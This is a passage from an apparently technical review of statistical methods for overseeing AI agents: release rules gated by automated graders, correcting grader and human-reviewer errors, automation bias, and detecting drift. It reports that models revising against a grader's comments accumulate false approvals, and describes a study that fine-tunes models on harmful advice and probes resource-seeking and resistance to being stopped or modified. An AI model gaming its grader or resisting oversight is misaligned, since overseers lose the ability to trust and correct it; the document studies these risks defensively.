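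They propose two levels of response to other alarms. If a score is slightly above the threshold, a person reads a random sample of recent reasoning. The agent goes offline only if the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the first flag remains unresolved for too long. A retailer could respond similarly to any alarm from a label-free monitor by raising the review fraction from 5% to 50% until the alarm is resolved. A CUSUM would then need about 520 refunds, instead of 5,200, to detect a rise to 3%.

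## Experiments on releasing work without review

A retailer that can measure its agent's error rate and notice when it rises must still decide which refunds to issue without review. A *release rule* decides this for each output, usually based on a score from an *automated grader*, a model that judges the agent's work in place of a person. The grader may approve answers that an expert would reject. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a way to use expert judgements to choose a release rule, with a stated confidence that errors among the released answers stay below a limit.

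### How the method approves a rule

In their system, one model writes an answer and a grader gives it a score from 0 to 1, with comments. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer goes out. Otherwise the first model revises it and tries again. If no answer passes within a fixed number of rounds, the task goes to a person. A rule therefore consists of a threshold and a round limit. Cho and Sun used thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and limits of one to ten rounds, which gives 30 candidate rules. The procedure is as follows:

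1. Draw a pilot task and assign it one of the three thresholds at random.
2. Run the system until an answer reaches that threshold or ten rounds have passed.
3. If an answer passes, have an expert judge it right or wrong. If none passes, keep the record anyway, because it counts towards the share of tasks that each rule automates.
4. Stop after a set number of expert judgements.
5. Test each rule's error rate against the tolerance.
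6. Of the rules that pass, use the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If none passes, people handle everything.

The test in step 5 uses the binomial model. Suppose a rule would have released R of the judged answers, and B of those were wrong. The p-value is the chance of B or fewer errors in R answers if the rule's true error rate equaled the tolerance, so a small p-value is evidence that the true rate is below the tolerance.

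With 30 rules, a bad one could easily pass by luck. Cho and Sun limit the chance of approving any bad rule to 10% with a weighted Holm correction, which divides the 10% among the rules beforehand. Each of the three ten-round rules gets one-ninth of it, and the other 27 rules share the rest. They test the rules in order, starting with the smallest p-value relative to its share. Each approval frees that rule's share for the remaining rules, and testing stops at the first failure. A ten-round rule always passes if its p-value is below 0.10/9, or 1.1%. With a 5% tolerance, that takes 88 released answers with no errors, 128 with one or 163 with two.

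### Why experts must judge what a rule would release

Cho and Sun prove that a stricter threshold can make the released answers less accurate. Raising the threshold or changing the round limit can raise or lower the error rate, because it changes which answer goes out. Having experts judge a random set of first drafts would be simpler, but it would require assuming that a stricter threshold improves accuracy.

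Extra rounds can be harmful because the model revises its answer in response to the grader's comments. According to Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, a grader may be reliable on isolated answers and still accumulate false approvals when a model keeps searching for an answer the grader will accept. The pattern was similar on Cho and Sun's hardest questions, where 13.5% of answers that reached a score of 0.90 in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached it later. Experts who judged only first drafts would have missed this difference.

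One judgement can count towards several rules. If an answer first reaches 0.95 in round three, every rule with that threshold and a limit of at least three rounds would release the same answer. The judgement usually doesn't count towards rules with a 1.00 threshold, because under those the model might have kept revising the answer.

### Results on financial questions

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company reports. A typical question was how fast one division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest. A small model wrote the answers and a stronger one graded them. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 88.7% in the tenth, so releasing every final answer would have meant an error rate of about 11%, above the 5% tolerance. Corrected benchmark answers stood in for expert judgements. The researchers drew pilot tasks from 7,495 of the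 questions, repeated each pilot 30 times, and tested the chosen rules on the other 1,000.

| How the rule was chosen | Expert judgements | Tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
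| Three scores of 0.90 or more in a row | none | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of 0.95 or more in a row | none | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | none | 1.30% | 0% |

The method's automation figures are averages over the 30 pilots, and they rise with the number of judgements because the method approved the same rule in more pilots. That rule releases the first answer to get a perfect score within ten rounds, and it automates 25% of tasks. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved the rule in three pilots and approved nothing in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29 pilots. A deployer runs only one pilot, so it would usually automate either a quarter of its tasks or none.

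The errors come from the same 1,000 test questions each time, so the steady 1.20% error rate is less precise than it looks. The rule released 250 answers, three of them wrong, which gives an upper bound of about 3.1%, still comfortably within the tolerance. Among the simple heuristics, the one that required five scores in a row at a threshold of 0.95 had 44 errors in 769 answers (5.7%), which is compatible with a true rate just under 5%. The other three heuristics with thresholds of 0.90 or 0.95 had error rates between 6.7% and 8.2%. Those that required repeated perfect scores automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

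The pilot needed thousands of judgements partly because it tested many rules at once. The grader gave scores of 0.90 or 0.95 much more often than perfect scores, so no more than about 13% of the judgements concerned the winning rule. A deployer who had chosen that rule beforehand and tested it alone could have approved it after 132 judged answers with at most three errors. If the true error rate is 1.2%, the chance of such a result is 92%. This calculation relies on hindsight, but it suggests testing a few strict rules first.

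If a rule takes 5,000 expert judgements to set up and then automates 25% of tasks, it will have saved that many judgements after 20,000 further tasks. The retailer handles 100,000 refunds a month, so it would reach that point in six days if its agent could also automate 25% of them. A firm with 1,000 tasks a month would need 20 months, and its supplier would probably change the model before then.

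The number of judgements needed also depends on how far the true error rate is below the tolerance. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, the method needed 600 judgements to reach its automation target reliably when the error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. The number grows roughly in proportion to one over the square of the gap between the error rate and the tolerance. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this growth, even if it can run the AI without limit and choose which answers experts see.

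On 1,676 especially hard questions, the rule requiring a perfect score had an error rate of 1.5%, but 800 judgements were never enough to approve it at a 5% tolerance. At a 10% tolerance, it was approved in 22 of the 30 pilots.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

Cho and Sun assume that the answering model, grader and kind of task stay the same as in the pilot, so the 90% confidence applies only while they do. If a supplier's update makes the grader more generous, more answers will be released, and the earlier judgements provide no evidence about the additional ones. A jump in the share of tasks released, such as from 25% to 40%, would be a good reason to stop releasing work without review. A steady share would not show that the guarantee still holds, so random review of released answers has to continue. Under Cho and Sun's method, a new version of the answering model or grader needs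 a new pilot, and they leave the use of earlier evidence to future work.

The guarantee also requires the pilot tasks to be independent. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar binomial test to 512 agent runs on 32 web tasks. With an error limit of 20%, the test allowed an automated grader to decide 98% of the runs. When they redrew the 32 tasks at random, errors exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the redraws, though the test should have kept this to at most 5%. Attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together, so the 512 runs carried about as much information as 39 independent ones. They instead estimated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs. They could not make the ordinary test fail in simulations, so the evidence against it comes from this one set of real runs.

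### Correcting automated grades with a human sample

A release rule uses the grader to decide individual cases. A deployer can also use the grader to estimate the overall error rate, with the kind of correction that Ameur and colleagues applied to predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for simple random samples. It takes the grader's average over a large set of cases and subtracts the grader's bias, measured on a much smaller set that humans reviewed.

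Suppose the retailer's reviewers check 1,000 refunds drawn at random. The grader scores those and another 20,000.

| | Reviewer says wrong | Reviewer says right |
|---|---|---|
| Grader says wrong | 16 | 14 |
| Grader says right | 4 | 966 |

The reviewers find an error rate of 2.0%, while the grader reports 3.0% on the same refunds, so it overstates the rate by one percentage point. If it reports 3.2% on the other 20,000, the corrected estimate is

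3.2% − (3.0% − 2.0%) = 2.2%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s²/1,000 + t²/20,000),

where s² is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the reviewer's, here 0.018, and t² is the variance of the grader's verdicts, here 0.031. This comes to 0.86 percentage points. The 1,000 human reviews alone give 2.0% with a margin of 0.87, so the 20,000 automated grades have added almost nothing. The grader disagreed with the reviewers on 18 refunds, nearly as many as the 20 errors the retailer is trying to count.

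With a worse grader, the corrected margin can be wider than the one from human reviews alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the grader a weight w, chosen from the data. In the example, the estimate becomes

2.0% + w × (3.2% − 3.0%).

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 2.1% with a margin of 0.67 percentage points. The human sample is now equivalent to about 1,650 reviews.

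Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning such a sample. If r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, n the number of human reviews and N the total number of graded cases, the reviews are worth

n/(1 − r² × (1 − n/N)).

In the retailer's case, r² is 0.42. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a grader is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. They also suggest that a grader with an r² of 0.4 multiplies the value of the human sample by about 1.5. The human sample must be random and should contain at least 30 cases. Nobody should use those cases to adjust the grader, because it would then look more accurate on them than it is on other cases.

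The correction is still needed even when the grader agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail grading, one strongly biased grader scored 0.81 on a standard agreement measure, a level usually called "almost perfect". Yet tests on its uncorrected grades reported a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

Like the textbook interval, the formula gives a margin that is too narrow when errors are very rare. This happens, for example, when reviewers find no errors in 250 refunds and the grader also passes all 250. The correction also assumes that the human sample and the large set come from the same mix of cases, so the retailer should measure the grader's bias again when gift returns surge in January.

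### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect grader

Sometimes the deployer only needs to show that the error rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this by estimating how often the grader flags wrong outputs (its true positive rate) and correct ones (its false positive rate). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses equivalent measures to correct an estimated score. Both methods estimate the two rates from a small set of outputs that people have judged.

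In the refund example, the grader flagged 16 of the 20 wrong refunds, or 80%, and 14 of the 980 correct ones, or 1.4%. Suppose the retailer wants to show that its error rate is below 3%. If the rate were exactly 3%, the grader would on average flag

1.4% + (80% − 1.4%) × 3% = 3.8%

of all refunds. A result below 3.8% would be enough if the retailer knew the two rates exactly. It has estimated them from 20 wrong refunds and 980 correct ones, so Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the cut-off to 3.0%. The grader flagged 3.2% of the 20,000, so the agent fails.

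It would have passed on the human reviews alone, since 20 errors in 1,000 give an upper bound of 2.9% on the error rate. Feng and colleagues derive when adding the grader makes the test more powerful than using human labels alone. With errors this rare, a grader that catches 80% of them would have to flag fewer than about 0.5% of correct refunds to meet that condition.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, small models classified toxic comments and hate speech, a larger model wrote answers that might be unsafe, and other models graded the results. The tests generally kept false certification to about 5%. With good graders, the method passed acceptable models more often than tests using human labels alone. Prediction-powered methods usually did better, though Feng and colleagues' method shows more directly what is wrong with a grader. None of these methods matched an ideal test given the grader's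 true rates, so uncertainty about the grader removes part of the benefit of automated grading.

Much of their simulated evidence concerns a failure limit of 25%, far above what a retailer would accept for refunds. Their guarantee also relies on the normal curve, and they warn that it may be imprecise when failures are rare. A deployer whose reviewers have found only two or three errors has little basis for estimating the true positive rate and would do better to use the exact bound from the human reviews.

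### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

An agent may take many steps to complete a task, and a grader can score each one. E-valuator, a method developed by Sadhuka and colleagues, uses these scores to stop a run that looks likely to fail. It needs a set of past runs with known outcomes, and uses some of them to learn how much more probable a given sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones. Wald's sequential test uses the same kind of probability ratio, but E-valuator has to estimate it, with a simple statistical model for each step.

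Errors in that estimate could cause too many false alarms, so the method sets its alarm level from the remaining past runs. It records the highest ratio reached in each successful run and picks a level that few of these ratios exceeded, with an allowance for the small sample. With the experiments' settings, a 10% limit on false alarms requires at least 49 successful runs at this stage. With fewer, the method never stops anything. A few hundred past runs in total were enough for good results.

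Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles, they set the false-alarm limit at 40%. E-valuator stopped 78% of the runs that would have failed and 31% of those that would have succeeded. Acting on the grader's raw scores stopped 84% of the failures but also 60% of the successes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, E-valuator reduced computing by 16% compared with letting every run finish, but the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 49%. That is a large loss of accuracy for the computing saved, unless a person takes over the stopped runs.

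The false-alarm limit does not control the share of errors in released work. Suppose an agent would get 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong. At the HotpotQA rates, E-valuator would stop 78 of the wrong refunds and 279 of the correct ones. Staff would have to handle those 357 cases, and the 643 released would include 22 errors, or 3.4%. With a less accurate agent, the false-alarm rate would stay the same but more errors would be released. Hegazy and colleagues instead limit the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted, which is closer to what a deployer releasing unreviewed work needs.

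### From benchmarks to live work

Cho and Sun's main result uses a benchmark with a correct answer for each question, but establishing those answers took considerable work. Automatic grading marked 30% of the 84,950 collected answers correct. Another AI model then checked answers against the original reports, and a researcher settled the unclear cases. This review raised the figure to 83% and changed the grades of 45,275 answers from wrong to right. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions that had no reliable answer. A live agent receives unclear requests too, and experts may disagree about them. The experiment used the same models throughout and drew the pilot and test questions from one pool, so the guarantee's main assumptions held by design.

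*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) describes a live system at T-Tech in which an agent first suggests actions to customer-support staff, who accept or correct them. A second model learns from this feedback to predict which actions staff would accept. The agent then acts alone when the predicted chance of acceptance is above a threshold, which is set so that staff would accept at least a chosen share, such as 90%, of the actions it takes alone.

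In a controlled comparison with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff. Average staff time per customer fell from 227 seconds to 139. Staff rated the correctness of the outcomes without knowing how each case had been handled, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but it does not rule out a small decline in quality.

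The feedback used to set the threshold records whether staff agreed with a suggestion, not whether it was correct. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejected suggestions and found that 37.2% of the rejections reflected personal preference or optional steps. Staff accepted 92% of suggested transfers but only 51% of suggested messages, where wording and tone matter more. They may also have accepted some suggestions that were wrong. A threshold based on this feedback therefore does not establish the true error rate unless somebody also checks a random sample against a written standard.

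The T-Tech system must also handle changes in its software and procedures. When monitoring detects a problem with one type of request, the system stops acting alone on that type and goes back to making suggestions. Staff then give new feedback on current cases, and the developers retrain the models and reset the threshold before automation resumes.

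## Experiments on how well people review AI decisions

Cho and Sun's method counts an answer as right if an expert judged it right, and most of the earlier calculations also assume that reviewers are correct. Testing this assumption requires cases with known answers, so researchers often plant errors. In such experiments, people have missed from under 10% to about 80% of the errors. The miss rate depends on the task, how rare the errors are, and whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own.

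### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

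The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad recommendations with the loss of good ones. The errors affected only half of the cases, so the difference on those cases was probably larger than the average.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

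Suggestions also change people's answers on questions that have several reasonable answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 annotators who assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The annotators felt more confident but worked no faster.

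This shift makes the annotators' labels a poor test of the model, though it does not prove that they made more mistakes, because the task is subjective. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on F1, a measure of overlap between two sets of labels that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A retailer may be inflating its agent's scores in the same way if reviewers see the agent's decision before making their own. Experts were also influenced in *The LLM Effect* (2024), where their labels' similarity to a model's rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions.

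One trial in ordinary medical practice found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had or had not used a chatbot before the consultation. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and they found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. These physicians saw their patients in person, whereas a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary has little independent evidence. The researchers also did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how many the physicians would have caught.

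### Reviewing an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

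In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. After 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer therefore can't infer reviewers' sensitivity from their confidence or from a log showing that they did some checking.

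Finding an error in a finished answer is also difficult. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged answers from a web-browsing agent, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the existing display of the agent's steps and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. The new display reduced the average time to catch an error from 271 to 230 seconds. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

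Neither experiment gives a figure that the retailer can adopt as is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks. Trained staff who know the returns policy might do better than these participants. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people, respectively.

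### Rare errors are easier to miss

Two-thirds of the coding tasks and half the web answers in these experiments contained an error, whereas a refund agent might get one decision in 100 wrong. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The rarity of each kind of target matters too. In a baggage-scanning game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

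Professionals show the same effect at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

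Searchers may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner or require stronger evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Telling reviewers to concentrate may not help much, because people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

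These percentages do not transfer directly to reviewing an agent's work. A searcher knows roughly what a weapon or tumour looks like, whereas a wrong refund may look normal until the reviewer compares it with the policy. But a reviewer who has read hundreds of correct refunds could also start giving up early or losing focus. Something similar may have happened in the coding experiment, where participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. A deployer should measure reviewers' sensitivity at about the error rate they normally face, because a training session full of errors would probably overstate their sensitivity.

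### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The correction requires the reviewers' sensitivity and their *specificity*, which is the share of correct decisions that they pass. If p is the true error rate, reviewers flag

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first part is real errors and the second is false flags. Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

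Feng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an imperfect automated grader. Suppose the retailer's reviewers flag 1.5% of refunds and have a sensitivity of 60%. With a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected error rate is 0.010/0.595, or 1.7%. With a specificity of 99%, it is only 0.8%. A small change in specificity matters a great deal when nearly all the decisions are correct. The simplest solution is to have a second person check every flag against the written policy and drop the false ones, which will bring specificity close to 100%. There will be few flags to check.

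For a clean sample, the cautious assumption is that specificity is exactly 100%. After 250 reviews with no flags, the exact upper bound on the rate of flagged decisions is 1.19%. Dividing by a sensitivity of 60% gives

1.19%/0.60 = 2.0%.

The 250 clean reviews therefore support an error rate below about 2.0%, not 1.2%. The retailer would need about 420 clean reviews to support a rate below 1.2%. If its reviewers had the 39% success rate from the coding experiment, 250 clean reviews would support only a rate below 3.1%.

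### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

The retailer can estimate sensitivity from the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch. TinyFish, a software vendor, recommends making planted cases look like ordinary work, tracking each reviewer separately and continuing the test indefinitely. If reviewers decide whether refunds go out, the retailer also has to make sure that no planted refund is paid.

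A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 45% to 74%. To allow for this uncertainty, the retailer can calculate the upper bound on the share of decisions flagged and the lower limit on sensitivity at 97.5% confidence each, then divide the first by the second. With 250 clean reviews, this raises the upper bound on the error rate to 1.46%/0.45, or about 3.2%. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the bound would be 2.8%.

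Planting many errors at once also makes errors more common, which could make reviewers more alert than usual. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their cases over nine months. A retailer that reviews 5,000 refunds a month could plant 50 errors in one month and raise the error rate by only one percentage point. A retailer that reviews 250 a month would need 20 months to do the same.

The choice of errors affects the result too. Success in the coding experiment ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but a test that uses only wrong refund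 amounts could still be a poor measure of whether they notice a missing identity check. Reusing the agent's own past errors makes the test more realistic, but those errors may be easier than average to catch, since somebody already found them.

Planted errors can also improve performance. Airports in many countries project images of fictitious weapons into scanned bags and tell the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students looking for a letter T among Ls. Adding screens with known targets and giving feedback on them improved detection on the ordinary screens without significantly increasing false alarms. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for two kinds of target, and planting only one kind did not improve detection of the other.

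The improvement may come with more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two ways of using the same reading time on simulated mammograms. Either two people read each image, or one person did and spent the remaining time on images with planted tumours. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting increased detection but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. It made the readers, mostly students, more willing to report a tumour but no better at telling tumours from the background. At a refund desk, an increase of that size would mean reviewers questioning many correct decisions.

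### Blind second review

In *blind second review*, another person checks the same decisions without knowing the first reviewer's verdicts. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of each reviewer's sensitivity without planted errors. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 real errors and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer's estimated sensitivity is 50%, because they caught six of the first reviewer's 12, and the first reviewer's is 60%, because they caught six of the second's 10. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20 errors, of which the two reviewers together found 16.

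This calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 10%. Each reviewer's true sensitivity is 50%. But the second reviewer catches 82% of the errors the first one finds, because most of those are easy, so the retailer would report a sensitivity of 82%.

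Visual search experiments suggest this problem is realistic. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same displays twice. For one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were independent. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect.

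A second review helps more when the reviewers have different weaknesses, as Litvak found when pooling AI systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. It helps less when both reviewers have seen the agent's answer. In the annotation experiment, all five annotators endorsed 8% of the model's labels when they worked unaided, but 38% when the screen already highlighted them. Reviewers can therefore agree closely because they saw the same suggestion.

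Having a second person review the whole queue would double the work, and giving the extra reviews to the same staff might make each review worse. TinyFish cites a hospital where a new records system increased interruptive drug alerts sixfold, and acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. To save time, the retailer could have a second person review a random tenth of the queue, including decisions that the first reviewer approved.

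### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Reviewers can also decide the case before they see what the agent did. For a refund, the reviewer would read the request, the order and the policy, record whether to pay and how much, and then see the agent's decision. TinyFish describes a similar procedure for Paige Prostate, a tool for examining tissue slides, in which the pathologist records a classification before the software shows its own.

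The evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the agent's answer comes mainly from the difference between aided and unaided answers in the annotation experiments, not from a trial of the order itself. Judging first prevents the agent's answer from influencing the first verdict, but it does not make the reviewer more competent or remove the low-prevalence effect. The extra time may be modest for short decisions. Annotators in the main experiment by Schroeder and colleagues took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 91 seconds with suggestions, although the second group also had to rate the suggestions. The method becomes impractical for longer work such as writing a program, because the reviewer would have to do the whole task before seeing the agent's version.

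A cheaper alternative is to show reviewers how reliable the AI's answer is likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which three of six ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, reviewers may start deferring to the traffic light instead and would then tend to miss the same errors as the rating models, so independent judgement is safer for a retailer trying to measure its error rate.

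### Disagreement and error

An unaided reviewer will sometimes disagree with an agent's correct decision, so the *agreement rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer agreed with, depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. The table shows two reviewers checking the same 1,000 refunds, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Attentive, fussy reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds caught | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
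| Correct refunds objected to | 49 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Agreement rate | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| True error rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A retailer that tracked only agreement would conclude that the agent had improved when the tired reviewer took over.

Objections to correct work can be common, as the preference-based rejections at T-Tech showed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent was working, and that some disagreed with its unstated assumptions. For example, the agent assumed the user lived in Washington state when pricing a children's museum, but not when pricing an aquarium. Either assumption could be right, depending on the user.

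Reviewers may also apply a different standard when they know a machine did the work. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria for code labelled as written by a language model. Those with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors but more quality or consistency problems, while those with less trust expected more logical errors.

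The retailer can separate disagreement from error by requiring reviewers to name the written rule that a decision broke, and by recording their preferences elsewhere. For disputed cases, it could follow the Australian breast-screening service that Chen and Howe describe, where a third radiologist decides when two disagree. But the third person never sees a case that the first two both got wrong. With the agent and the attentive reviewer as the first two, that would leave out eight wrong refunds among the 939 they agree on. The retailer can find such errors only by rechecking a random sample of the decisions that the reviewer endorsed.

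## Experiments that induce drift and try to detect it

Live review compares reviewers' judgments of this month's decisions with the judgments reviewers made in an earlier month. If the results differ, the agent, the mix of requests or the reviewers may have changed. A deployer can rule out the last two by asking the agent the same questions before and after a change and scoring the answers the same way. To find out how small a change such questions can detect, researchers test them on models they have deliberately altered.

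### Known doses of bad advice

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B answers directly. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan kept the questions and the amount of training fixed and varied only the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice, from none to all.

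Kaplan's test questions covered subjects other than medicine because earlier research by Betley and colleagues, which Kaplan cites, had found that training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest, which tested whether the model would decline resources or access that its task didn't require. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified by its operator. Each question came in six wordings, which made 180 prompts per set. A third set had 35 harmful requests that a model should refuse. A separate language model then labelled each answer as aligned or not.

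Six wordings of one question provide less evidence than six independent questions, just as ten refunds from one batch provide less than ten independent refunds. Kaplan found that the correlation between wordings tripled the variance of some comparisons, so 180 prompts could carry as little information as 60 independent ones. The intervals come from resampling whole questions to account for this correlation.

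Kaplan compared each altered model with a copy trained only on correct advice, because any further training can change behaviour. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. A deployer who compared only the original model with the final version might have attributed that drop to the harmful advice.

### Comparing a model with itself

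Every version of each model answered every prompt twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the runs typically differed by about 3 points. Across 40 versions and settings, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. Someone who tested an agent once before an update and once after it could easily see a 3-point fall when nothing had changed.

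Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that each set of questions would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The table shows typical values in percentage points.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
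| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

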